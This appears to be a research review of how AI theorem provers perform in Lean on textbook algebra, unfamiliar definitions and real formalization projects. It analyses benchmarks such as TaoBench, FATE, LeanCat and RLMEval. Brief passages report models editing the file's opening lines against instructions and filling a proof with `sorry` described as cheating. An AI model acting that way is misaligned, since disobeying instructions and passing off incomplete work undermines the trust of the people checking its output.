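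DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version of the squeeze theorem in 2 of 128 attempts and Mathlib's in none. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the model found the explicit ε and δ easier to work with. That is plausible, but two successes are almost no evidence for it, because if the versions were equally hard, both successes would still fall on the same version half the time. The contrast with backwards induction is more informative. Tao's squeeze theorem uses a new definition of a limit but keeps Mathlib's real numbers, so all the usual lemmas about inequalities and absolute values still apply, and in this one case the prover did no worse with the new definition.

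### Unfamiliar definitions or missing lemmas?

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is generalization across definitional frameworks, not the difficulty of the task. But the two versions in a pair can need proofs of very different lengths. They supplied only the context each statement needs to compile, and they note that models often have to refer to material outside it. They leave collecting all the useful context to future work.

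The Mathlib twins, by contrast, come with a library of over 230,000 theorems, according to *Lean Finder* (2025), which describes a search engine for Mathlib. Even in Mathlib, users run into small gaps in the middle of a proof. *MathlibLemma* (2026), which describes a system for filling such gaps, argues that they can hurt language models because a model can't cite a lemma that isn't there. Someone who works with ten new definitions has a great many such gaps. We would therefore expect the steep decline with the number of local definitions whether the problem was missing lemmas or unfamiliarity, so the decline doesn't help to decide between them.

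GPT-5.1 proved 41 of Tao's set-theory exercises, so a capable model can do most of that chapter without the missing lemmas. The provers' failures there must therefore be at least partly due to the provers themselves. They may have misused the new definitions, or they may be bad at building up a series of small lemmas before the main proof, which contest problems seldom require. Their reasoning was also limited to 8,192 tokens, which would make long proofs harder whatever the definitions.

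Two further experiments would help to separate these explanations:

- Researchers could give the provers Tao's versions together with the lemmas that the book has already proved by that point. If the scores recovered, missing lemmas would be the main cause.
- They could copy Mathlib's definitions under new names, along with renamed copies of every lemma that a known proof cites. The same proof would then work with the names changed, so a drop would have to come from unfamiliarity.

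Both experiments have flaws. Extra lemmas lengthen the prompt, which may itself confuse a model, and a model might recognize a renamed Mathlib definition. *GenLimitLib* (2026), on a Lean library for a mathematical theory of language learning, includes a comparison with a suitable structure. Models in every condition receive the same definitions, Lean target and 90 minutes, but the supporting material they can consult differs.

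*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) reports the closest existing test to the renaming experiment. Li used the 68 theorems of the Natural Number Game, a teaching game in which players build up arithmetic from basic axioms in Lean. For each theorem, the prompt contained the definitions, the allowed tactics and all the earlier theorems. Li then replaced the names with increasingly random strings, in five steps, until no trace of words like "add" or "succ" remained, and gave each model five attempts per theorem at every level.

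DeepSeek-Prover-V2 took longer to answer when the names were scrambled, but its accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.31). Neither did that of the general reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, though GPT-5's change was close to significant (p = 0.09). GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were significantly less accurate with scrambled names. Li therefore divides the models by whether they reason at length. Specialized training in Lean did not make DeepSeek-Prover-V2 fragile.

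This result favours the missing-lemma explanation, because the prover handled unrecognizable arithmetic when it was given the earlier theorems. It is not decisive, though. Finding no significant change over 68 theorems doesn't rule out a moderate one. Scrambled names also leave the structure of arithmetic intact, and the natural numbers must be the most familiar structure of all. Li found no model that explicitly translated the strange terms back, but a model could use the resemblance without stating it. Tao's sets also differ from Mathlib's in how they work, as well as in name.

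### Rewording, renaming and new versions of Lean

Rewording alone explains very little of the drop on TaoBench. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B lost 33 and 28 points there, but only a few points on the miniF2F rewrites by Olejniczak and colleagues. With one attempt per problem, Goedel-Prover's score fell from 58.9% on the original test problems to 56.0% on the rewrites, and DeepSeek-Prover's fell from 58.0% to 53.4%. With 32 attempts, their scores fell from 77.5% to 76.7% and from 75.0% to 73.0%.

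Provers lose more accuracy on restatements that slightly change the mathematics. Ineq-Comp is a benchmark of inequalities and transformed versions that have similar proofs but are not strictly equivalent. Olejniczak and colleagues ran the 7B DeepSeek prover on it without reasoning and with 64 attempts. The prover solved 66.7% of the originals and 37.3% of the transformed versions. Some of that drop must come from extra difficulty, since the transformations add algebra.

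The same researchers found a partial remedy. They generate variants of a statement, keep the seven whose text has the highest average probability under the prover, and divide the proof attempts among those and the original. Lean can convert a proof of any variant into a proof of the original. This raised the score on the transformed inequalities from 37.3% to 45.5% with the same number of attempts. The rewrites rely on equivalences that Mathlib already contains. A prover might similarly restate Tao's limits as Mathlib limits, but it would first have to prove that the two definitions agree.

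Definitions can also become unfamiliar to a prover when Mathlib changes. *Lean Refactor* (2026), which describes a system for rewriting Lean proofs, reports that the library changes almost weekly, while a language model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3-mini was asked for a Lean 4 proof but used syntax from Lean 3, an older and incompatible language. That was an extreme case, and o3-mini is now an old model.

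*Growing Mathlib* (2025) explains that when maintainers rename a lemma, they can keep the old name as a deprecated alias, which Lean accepts with a warning that points to the new name. Once they delete the alias, Lean rejects the old name just as it would reject an invented one. Provers do invent plausible lemma names, and Yuan and colleagues list this among the common reasons for failed proofs. Old proofs are harder to protect from other changes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that updates can restructure a definition or change how a tactic behaves.

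*Lean Pool* (2026), about an archive of formalized mathematics that AI agents maintain, shows how often updates break things. Its maintainers took unchanged projects and compiled them with newer versions of Lean and its libraries:

| Upgrade | Projects that failed to compile |
|---|---|
| Lean 4.30 to 4.31 | 44 of 59 (75%) |
| Lean 4.31 to 4.32 | 58 of 91 (64%) |
| Lean 4.32 to 4.33 | 100 of 143 (70%) |
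| Between two test releases of 4.33 | 19 of 145 (13%) |

One broken line is enough to make a project fail, so the failure rate for a single proof must be far lower than the rate for whole projects. A short contest proof that relies on `norm_num` and `linarith` will probably keep working after many upgrades. Advanced mathematics tends to need proofs that cite a dozen specialized lemmas, and these are more likely to break.

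Lean versions also affect TaoBench. Tao's exercises need Lean 4.23 or later, whereas the faulty DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined were for Lean 4.9. If both halves of each pair ran in the newer version, outdated lemma names would have caused more failures on the Mathlib twins, because their proofs cite the library more often, so the measured gap would be slightly too small. The 32B BFS-Prover-V2 solved 105 of the Mathlib twins, but it has no measured gap because the software that connects it to Lean did not support a Lean version recent enough for Tao's originals.

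## Advanced algebra and other abstract mathematics

Benchmarks in advanced algebra mostly keep Mathlib's definitions but cover subjects that competitions rarely touch, whereas TaoBench uses elementary mathematics with new definitions. In 2025, competition-trained provers solved many undergraduate algebra exercises but almost nothing at graduate level. The general models of the time also failed at graduate level, so the provers' training can't fully explain their failure.

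### From an inequality to a ring

Contest inequalities are usually about real numbers, and a tactic often does most of the work:

```lean
example (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The tactic `nlinarith` tries to prove the goal by combining known inequalities. Here it needs only the hint that (a − b)² is never negative.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *FATE*, give an example of an undergraduate exercise in algebra. Apart from the names and order of its hypotheses, it looks like this in Lean:

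```lean
example {R : Type*} [Ring R] [IsDomain R] {m n : ℕ} {a b : R}
    (m_pos : 0 < m) (n_pos : 0 < n)
    (same_m : a ^ m = b ^ m) (same_n : a ^ n = b ^ n)
    (no_common : Nat.Coprime m n) : a = b := by
  sorry
```

A ring is a set whose elements can be added, subtracted and multiplied, and a domain is a ring in which a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. The theorem is that if two elements a and b of a domain have the same m-th power and the same n-th power, where m and n have no common factor, then a = b.

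On paper the proof takes a few lines. Because m and n have no common factor, some multiple of m is one more than a multiple of n, say um = vn + 1. Then

a · a^(vn) = a^(um) = b^(um) = b · b^(vn) = b · a^(vn)

so (a − b) · a^(vn) = 0, and one of the two factors must be zero. If it is the first, a = b. If it is the second, a is 0, and then b is 0 as well.

For this proof, the prover mostly has to cite Mathlib's lemmas about powers, coprime numbers and cancellation, each by its exact name and in the right form. The proof involves no calculation with particular numbers. `nlinarith` doesn't help because an arbitrary ring has no notion of "less than", and `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, doesn't apply because it requires that xy = yx, which the Lean statement doesn't assume. (The original exercise is about integral domains, where xy = yx normally holds, but the same proof works for the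 slightly more general Lean version.) Graduate-level theorems need longer chains of lemmas about more specialized objects.

Models sometimes use arithmetic tactics on abstract algebra problems where those tactics fail. Yuan and colleagues print a GPT-5.4 proof about the order of a group element x, which is the smallest positive power of x that equals the identity. The proof establishes that this order divides 3 and isn't 1, then calls `omega` to conclude that it is 3. The conclusion follows, but `omega` can't use "divides 3" because it is not a linear condition on the unknown order. The proof needed a lemma about the divisors of a prime.

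### The three levels of FATE

FATE covers abstract and commutative algebra. FATE-M has 150 undergraduate textbook exercises, most of them from the REAL-Prover project. FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours exams or graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond.

Problems about finite groups show how the levels differ. A group is simple if its only normal subgroups are itself and the trivial one, and Sylow's theorems limit how many subgroups of certain prime-power orders a group can have. In FATE-M, a single application of these theorems can be enough to solve a problem. One FATE-H problem is to prove that no group of order 56 is simple. There must be either 1 or 8 subgroups of order 7. If there is 1, it is normal. If there are 8, they contain 8 × 6 = 48 elements of order 7, and the remaining 8 elements are only enough for one subgroup of order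 8, which is therefore normal. A FATE-X problem is to prove the same for order 1785, or 3 × 5 × 7 × 17. Counting leaves several cases open here, and settling them requires working out how the subgroups of order 17 interact with those of order 3.

Nearly twenty PhDs and postdocs in algebra spent four days choosing 400 candidate problems for the two harder levels. They drew on more than 20 textbooks, public exams, research papers and the Stacks Project, an online reference work. Five Mathlib contributors then formalized 200 of the candidates, and two reviewers each spent over 20 hours checking the formalizations. About 38% of the FATE-X problems need definitions that Mathlib lacked, 2.4 of them on average, so FATE-X, like TaoBench, partly tests how provers handle unfamiliar definitions.

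To measure how hard the problems are for people, Jiang and colleagues gave PhD students and postdocs in algebra five problems each and two and a half hours to solve them in ordinary language. The participants solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they were given and 21% of the FATE-X problems.

Each model made 64 attempts per problem and wrote whole proofs, without using Lean's error messages:

| Model | FATE-M | FATE-H | FATE-X |
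|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 62.7% | 3% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 48.7% | 2% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover, 72B | 36.0% | 2% | 0% |
| o3 | 51.3% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 235B | 16.0% | 0% | 0% |

The FATE-M column suggests that competition training carries over to abstract mathematics. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, on the same base model, and the prover scored 28 points higher. Some of this lead may have come from the prover's fine-tuning data, which included variants of textbook exercises from ProofNet, or from DeepSeek-R1 often changing the opening lines of the Lean file against instructions. Much of the prover's success also came from repeated sampling, since on a single attempt it scored about 25%, level with o3.

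DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved only 7% of PutnamBench with 16 times as many attempts, even though Putnam problems are closer to its training data. It therefore handles easy exercises in less familiar subjects much better than hard problems in familiar ones.

The general model o3 also dropped to 3% on FATE-H. The other general models scored 0%, but with 100 problems, the difference between 0% and 3% is too small to mean much. No model solved any problem on FATE-X. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether competition training was a handicap. The subjects also change between the levels, from a large share of field theory in FATE-H to more commutative algebra in FATE-X. Jiang and colleagues checked each level with a later Lean version than the previous level, so outdated lemma names may have caused more failures on the harder problems.

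### Correct arguments and failed proofs

DeepSeek-R1 and the three provers all worked out an informal proof before writing any Lean, without being told to. Experts in algebra graded one informal proof per problem and ignored the Lean code:

| Model | FATE-H, informal (1 attempt) | FATE-H, Lean (64 attempts) | FATE-X, informal (1 attempt) | FATE-X, Lean (64 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
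| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1's informal proofs were about as reliable as the algebraists' on FATE-H and more reliable on FATE-X, although the algebraists had only half an hour per problem. Its score on FATE-X rose from 33% to 43% when it was asked for only an informal proof and shown no Lean, so having to write Lean may have made its mathematics slightly worse.

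Jiang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is translating a correct argument into Lean. This is broadly convincing, but translation can involve a lot of mathematics. An informal proof may cite any standard theorem, but if Mathlib lacks that theorem, the prover has to prove it in Lean first. This must matter on FATE-X, where Mathlib also lacks some of the definitions. It is probably less important on FATE-H, because a later system proved 80 of the 100 problems in Lean.

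The researchers also counted the kinds of error in attempts where the informal proof was right and the Lean proof failed. Most attempts contained several kinds:

| Error | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 39 attempts | DeepSeek-R1, 71 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misused Mathlib lemmas and definitions | 35 | 70 |
| Mistakes about Lean's syntax, types or tactics | 36 | 70 |
| Altered the opening lines of the file | not counted | 63 |
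| Other lapses, such as a leftover `sorry`, endless repetition or unmatched brackets | 19 | 18 |
| Lean proof departed from the informal argument | 3 | 0 |

Many invented names were close to real ones. One of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs cited `MonoidHom.ker_normal` for the fact that the kernel of a homomorphism is a normal subgroup. Mathlib has this fact under the name `normal_ker`.

The Lean proofs rarely departed from the informal arguments. In one exception, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had to show that the sine of 1° is algebraic, meaning that it is a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. The model correctly wrote the sine in terms of roots of unity in its informal argument, but its Lean proof used a lemma that applies only if the real numbers are finite-dimensional over the rationals, which they are not.

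Jiang and colleagues suggest that searching Mathlib for relevant theorems could help. By their counts, correct Mathlib citations alone would have allowed at most 3 of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 39 attempts and 1 of DeepSeek-R1's 71 to pass, because the rest also contained mistakes about Lean itself. A model that could both search Mathlib and see Lean's error messages might fix both kinds of mistake, but these models had only one chance per attempt.

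### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on reflection

The provers' informal proofs were much worse than DeepSeek-R1's. To find out why, Jiang and colleagues read the reasoning of three models with the same base: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-V3, a general model without long reasoning. They attribute the difference to "effective reflection", the ability to find a flaw in an argument, work out its cause and repair it.

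On the problem about groups of order 56, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 quickly reached the key observation that the 8 leftover elements must form the only subgroup of order 8. It then switched to a slightly different count, dropped that, tried a third approach with a counting error it didn't correct, and finally returned to its first idea. In another problem, it misread Mathlib's definition of the height of an ideal, derived a contradiction and concluded that the problem was wrong. In a third, it filled the proof with `sorry` and described this as cheating. DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself more usefully, but it also lost track of long arguments. In the problem about the group of order 1785, it proved a fact for one case and later used it as if it held in general.

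There is no sign that training on Lean damaged DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reasoning. Its informal proofs on FATE-H were correct 39% of the time, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's 40%. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have gained something from its training in reasoning that the prover did not.

The prompts also differed. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to solve the problem step by step, but asked DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 for a proof plan with the main steps and strategies. Graders then judged the text as a proof. A good plan can omit steps that a proof needs, so some of the 32-point difference may come from the prompts.

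### Seed-Prover 1.5

In December 2025, about a month after FATE came out, ByteDance reported far better results. *Seed-Prover 1.5* compares its new system with an earlier version and with Goedel-Prover-V2:

| System | Budget per problem | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 64 attempts | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Seed-Prover 1.0, medium setting | 18 days on one H20 chip | 50% | 35% | 9% |
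| Seed-Prover 1.5, agent alone | up to 64 tries with tools | 54% | 57% | 10% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 10 days on one H20 chip | 88% | 80% | 33% |

The H20 is an Nvidia AI processor. The agent's 64 attempts are not comparable to Goedel-Prover-V2's 64, because each of the agent's attempts can include up to 28 tool calls. When an attempt fails, the agent can also summarize it and start again from the summary.

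The agent keeps each lemma that Lean accepts, so it never has to rewrite it. During reinforcement learning, the agent received a reward of +1 for a complete proof and −1 otherwise. Its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

In the full system, the agent works with two other models:

1. A language model specialized in informal proofs writes one for the theorem, divided into lemmas.
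2. A sketch model turns this into a Lean proof that depends on lemmas marked `sorry`. To earn a reward in training, a sketch had to satisfy Lean and contain at least three lemmas. It also had to get a high grade from a language-model judge, and a single false lemma was enough to disqualify it.
3. The agent tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the sketch model revises the sketch. If it can do neither, the system writes an informal proof of that lemma and splits it again.

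The splitting can go four levels deep. After that the system restarts with the lemmas it has already proved and can go four levels further.

The scores for the agent alone are the most useful for judging transfer. The agent did about equally well on PutnamBench and FATE-H, so the two seem similarly difficult for a system with its training and tools. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 13% of PutnamBench but only 2% of FATE-H. At its PutnamBench success rate, it would have solved about 13 FATE-H problems, and the chance of solving 2 or fewer would have been roughly 1 in 10,000. Its low FATE-H score therefore probably reflects a weakness in graduate algebra, not just the general difficulty of the problems.

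The new agent's gains over Seed-Prover 1.0 support the same conclusion. It scored 4 points higher on PutnamBench and 22 points higher on FATE-H. ByteDance changed several things at once, but two of them would probably help more with algebra. The new agent was trained on formalized graduate textbooks, and it could search Mathlib, which it did about ten times per problem on FATE-H and only once or twice on PutnamBench.

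However, the textbooks raise the possibility of contamination, because some came from Springer's series Graduate Texts in Mathematics. Jiang and colleagues drew FATE problems from standard textbooks, and the two they name as examples, Serge Lang's *Algebra* and David Eisenbud's *Commutative Algebra*, are both in that series. If ByteDance formalized these two books, the system may have trained on some of the test problems. Even without any overlap, its results measure what a prover can do after training on graduate algebra rather than how far contest training generalizes.

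FATE-X remained much harder, which ByteDance's researchers attribute to the complexity of the problems and gaps in Mathlib. But the full system raised the score from 10% to 33%, so breaking problems into lemmas evidently helps at this level too.

By 2026, researchers were also using FATE-H to test other kinds of systems. *M2F* (2026) presents a system that translates whole textbooks into Lean. It uses FATE-H because the statements are already in Lean, so the score measures only proving. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) compares search engines for Mathlib by giving each one to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the general model Sonnet 5 with a limit of $1 per problem. Without a semantic search engine, one run through the 100 problems cost about $94. Unless some attempts went over the limit, the agent spent at least 50 cents on at least 88 of the problems, so it rarely finished quickly.

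The 2025 results for general models are also out of date. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* that general models used to need special training to write Lean well and that recent ones have largely closed the gap.

### LeanCat

Category theory is even more abstract. It studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, and a typical proof constructs a map and shows that it is the only one with a certain property. *LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 problems that three experts selected, mostly from textbooks. It tests whether a prover can work with Mathlib's most general definitions. Mathlib also lacks lemmas that would help with some of the hardest problems.

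Five general-purpose models wrote proofs from the Lean statements alone. With 4 attempts per problem, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 12% of the problems, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each solved 8%, GPT-5.2 solved 7%, and Kimi-K2 solved 4%. Together they solved only 14 different problems.

Xu and colleagues emphasize that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55% on Easy problems and 0% on High-difficulty ones. Part of this drop comes from how the problems were labeled. Human judges determined half of each problem's difficulty rating, and the other half depended on how many of the same five models could solve it in a separate run with search and error messages. A problem was therefore more likely to be labeled High if these models failed on it.

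Xu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and another specialized prover 32 attempts per problem. They report near-zero success on the 80 Medium and High problems and conclude that specialized provers fail to generalize beyond their training. But no general model solved more than two of the same 80 problems. Since both kinds of model failed, as they did on FATE-H, the result is weak evidence about competition training in particular.

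Scores were higher with an agent called LeanBridge, which searches Mathlib, writes a proof and revises it using Lean's error messages, up to four times. GPT-5.2's score rose from 7% to 24% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 12% to 21%. The agent also received each problem in ordinary language, which the models in the first test did not. The gain could come from the search, the error messages or the description, so the paper's claim that search and revision are "strict necessities" is too strong.

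### MathAdv

MathAdv, which Yuan and colleagues released in August 2026, is broader and measures how performance varies across 13 subjects, from number theory to topology. Besides Lean theorems, it has questions in ordinary language that test whether a model can find the answer or recognize the relevant theorem.

Goedel-Prover-V2 had the highest overall score, proving 70 of 320 theorems (21.9%). The paper counts only 298 problems with Lean statements, which would raise the score to 23.5%. Goedel-Prover-V2 had 32 initial attempts per problem and two rounds of corrections. GPT-5.4, with 32 attempts and no corrections, solved 10.6%.

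GPT-5.4's Lean score clearly understates its mathematical knowledge. The model chose the right theorem or concept in 83% of the multiple-choice questions and got 64% of the direct-answer questions right. However, the direct-answer questions are a different mix of problems, with 25 of the 81 in calculus and only 2 in abstract algebra.

Two older versions of Goedel-Prover answered about 20% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, roughly the rate expected from guessing among five options. They may have been unable to answer in the required format. When Yuan and colleagues added the correct multiple-choice answer to the Lean prompt as a hint, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 proved more theorems, but the two older Goedel provers proved substantially fewer. The Goedel provers may have been unable to interpret the hint, or the unfamiliar prompt may have reduced their performance.

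The results by subject show where the specialized prover had its advantage:

| Subject | Theorems | Goedel-Prover-V2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Linear algebra | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Real analysis | 31 | 11 | 3 |
| Probability | 54 | 11 | 4 |
| Abstract algebra | 30 | 7 | 5 |
| Functional analysis | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Topology | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The other six subjects | 142 | 20 | 11 |

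In the first four subjects, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 42 theorems and GPT-5.4, a general model, proved 17. In abstract algebra, functional analysis and topology combined, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 8 of 63 and GPT-5.4 proved 6. Most of the prover's lead therefore came from subjects closer to competition mathematics. A limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt may have held both models back. On FATE-H, where the limit was 64,000, Goedel-Prover-V2 used 13,700 on average.

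## Theorems and open goals in real formalization projects

Most problems in FATE, LeanCat and MathAdv come from textbooks, and each one stands alone. When mathematicians use Lean for research, they work in projects of many files, where a theorem can depend on dozens of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib doesn't contain. In tests on such projects, competition-trained provers have proved between 3% and 17% of the theorems. The rates are low partly because the provers often could not see the lemmas they needed, but they still failed on most theorems when they had more of those lemmas.

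### How a Lean project is built

A large project usually starts with a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that sets out the definitions, theorems and proofs leading to the final result and links them to their Lean counterparts. Contributors write the theorem statements in Lean, put `sorry` where the proofs should go, and replace each `sorry` with a proof over the following months. Letson and colleagues plotted the number of `sorry` marks over time in the project on Carleson's theorem, which concerns the convergence of Fourier series. The count jumped whenever someone added a section, then fell slowly as people supplied proofs.

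The theorems in the blueprint are the project's main theorems. The rest are auxiliary lemmas, technical facts needed for the formalization. Auxiliary lemmas make up 72% to 86% of all theorems in five of the six projects that Poiroux and colleagues studied.

Here is one of the simplest main theorems, from FLT3, a project that proves Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes:

```lean
lemma lambda_not_dvd_Y : ¬ λ ∣ S.Y := by
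  intro h
  have hyp := dvd_mul_of_dvd_right h (S.u₂ * S.Y^2)
  rw [show ↑(u₂ S) * Y S ^ 2 * Y S = ↑S.u₂ * S.Y^3 by ring] at hyp
  rw [← u₂_Y_spec] at hyp
  apply lambda_not_dvd_y S
  simp [hyp]
```

S is a supposed solution to an equation, and earlier parts of the project define λ, y, Y and u₂. The proof assumes that λ divides Y. Then λ divides u₂Y³, which equals y by the lemma `u₂_Y_spec`. This contradicts the lemma `lambda_not_dvd_y`, which states that λ does not divide y. The argument is easier than most contest problems, but it depends on the definition of Y and these two lemmas, which a prover lacks if the project wasn't in its training data or prompt.

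Projects also run into gaps in Mathlib. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) lists small facts that its project had to add to the library. Mathlib had no lemmas about the radical of an integer, which is the product of its distinct prime factors. It also lacked a convenient lemma stating that x and x + 1 have no common factor.

### RLMEval

Poiroux and colleagues built RLMEval from 613 main theorems in six projects, all of which had human proofs, so every theorem was provable. Each prover received the part of the file before the theorem and made 128 attempts. In easy mode it could use all the project's earlier lemmas. In normal mode the researchers withheld the auxiliary lemmas, so the prover had to do without them or prove equivalents itself.

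The 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored highest, at 8.8% in normal mode and 14.7% in easy mode. When it also received the blueprint's informal proof, it reached 10.3% and 16.7%. The same model solves about 75% of miniF2F with a quarter of the attempts.

These percentages give each project equal weight, whatever its size. Counted over all 613 theorems, the prover solved 47 in normal mode and 80 in easy mode from the statements alone, and 55 and 92 with informal proofs. The results vary widely by project:

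| Project | Subject | Main theorems | Average human proof, in lines | Normal mode | Easy mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLT3 | Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes | 84 | 8.8 | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| TLB | Information and probability theory | 124 | 11.2 | 10.5% | 21.8% |
| FLT | Fermat's Last Theorem | 52 | 12.8 | 9.6% | 25.0% |
| PNT | Prime number theorem | 99 | 16.7 | 4.0% | 12.1% |
| PFR | A conjecture in combinatorics | 144 | 23.2 | 0.7% | 4.9% |
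| Carleson | Fourier analysis | 110 | 27.0 | 2.7% | 1.8% |

FLT3 is unusual because only 16% of its theorems are auxiliary lemmas. Its blueprint is divided into small steps, and its main theorems have proofs about as long as those of the auxiliary lemmas in PFR. This helps explain its high score and why easy mode made no difference there, since the researchers had few auxiliary lemmas to withhold. In the other five projects combined, access to the auxiliary lemmas raised the prover's successes from 26 to 61 out of 529, a much larger effect than in the overall averages.

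Scores fall almost steadily as the human proofs get longer. The provers' successful proofs averaged between 2.5 and 6 lines, compared with 16.6 for the human proofs in the benchmark. Nearly every successful proof was longer than the human proof of the same theorem, so the provers mainly proved theorems that a person could prove in a few lines. Much of the drop in scores from miniF2F is therefore probably due to harder theorems, although long proofs also tend to cite more of a project's own lemmas.

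Informal proofs helped only a little, perhaps because blueprint authors write for people who know the project. For one theorem in PFR about the entropy of three random variables, the entire informal proof is "Immediate from conditional-vanish and conditional-mutual-alt." A typical theorem in Carleson has a longer informal proof, but it cites five earlier facts by their labels.

Poiroux and colleagues also ran Llemma, a model from 2023 whose developers trained it on mathematical text but not specifically for proof search. These are the numbers of theorems that each model solved from the statement alone:

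| Model | Normal mode | Easy mode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 47 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 36 | 60 |
| Llemma, 7B | 26 | 50 |
| Goedel-Prover, first version | 24 | 35 |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 7B | 15 | 19 |

In easy mode, Llemma solved more than twice as many theorems as Kimina-Prover, a difference too large to be due to chance, though its lead over Goedel-Prover could be. Llemma can't have memorized the proofs, because it was released before any of the projects began. Its score nearly doubled when it had the auxiliary lemmas, while Kimina-Prover's barely improved. Kimina-Prover also gained little from Tao's definitions in TaoBench. Competition training may have made some provers worse at using the material around a theorem, but it doesn't have to, since both DeepSeek provers made good use of the lemmas.

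The researchers point out that they tested only 7B models, and that provers trained on self-contained theorems may handle long files badly. They doubt that the 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would score highly. Increasing the number of attempts from 32 to 128 raised the 7B version's normal-mode score only from 7.2% to 8.8%.

The token limits listed in the paper's settings are a more serious constraint. Every model except Kimina-Prover could write at most 1,024 tokens, and the prompt and answer together could not exceed 4,096. This left no room for DeepSeek-Prover-V2's usual reasoning, which runs to several thousand tokens. The prompt could hold only about 3,000 tokens of the file, whereas in another benchmark the text before the theorem averages 18,000 tokens in files from PFR and 11,000 in files from PNT. If RLMEval's files are similar, the prompts often left out most of what the project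 had already established, even in easy mode.

The true drop is therefore probably smaller than 75% to 9%. But limited room for reasoning can explain only part of the drop. In TaoBench, the same 7B model without reasoning still proved 55% of the Mathlib versions. Kimina-Prover had four times the token limits and did worst of all.

### What the rest of the file adds

*miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024) measured how much local context helps by giving models the same theorems with and without it. The 762 theorems come from PFR, PNT, Mathlib, a textbook, and projects on physics and scientific computing. With 8 attempts, GPT-4o proved 11.7% of the test theorems from the statements alone and 27.1% when also given the preceding part of the file.

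Two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model were fine-tuned, one to choose tactics from the current goal alone and the other from the goal and up to 1,024 tokens of the surrounding file. The first proved 19.5% of the project theorems and the second 35.9%. On miniF2F, where there is no surrounding file to use, they scored 32.8% and 33.6%. Two provers can therefore score about the same on contest problems while one proves almost twice as many theorems in a real project.

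To find out which parts of a file matter, Hu and colleagues took one file from PFR and showed the models more and more of it:

| What the model saw | Small fine-tuned model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the file | 14% | 8% |
| Environment, such as imports | 26% | 2% |
| Definitions as well | 25% | 9% |
| Statements of earlier lemmas as well | 27% | 22% |
| Proofs of those lemmas as well | 33% | 34% |
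| Comments as well | 35% | 32% |

Definitions alone barely helped GPT-4o. Its score rose when it could cite earlier lemmas, and again when it could imitate their proofs. This fits the suggestion that missing lemmas, not just unfamiliar definitions, lowered the scores on TaoBench. The evidence is limited because the percentages are based on only 85 theorems and both models are now old.

The gains from context also depend on the choice of theorems. For PNT, the researchers picked files whose theorems depend heavily on each other, and GPT-4o's score rose from 7% to 32%. On the main set of PFR theorems, where human proofs average 27 lines, GPT-4o's score rose only from 2% to 6%, and the fine-tuned model didn't improve.

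Material from a project's other files was harder to use. The researchers used a search tool to pick the 20 most relevant definitions and lemmas from the imported files, then added them to the prompt. On a set of PFR theorems chosen for their dependence on other files, GPT-4o's score rose from 35% to 40%, but the small fine-tuned model's fell from 44% to 16%. The fine-tuned model had not been trained on such prompts, and the additions may have crowded out or obscured the context it had learned to use.

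### Open gaps in current projects

RLMEval and miniCTX consist of theorems that people have already proved. For SorryDB, Letson and colleagues collected `sorry` marks that were still open in 78 public Lean projects in January 2026. They found 5,663 and tested a sample of 1,000, favouring recent ones and a wide range of projects. (FormalML, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, draws mainly on two projects.)

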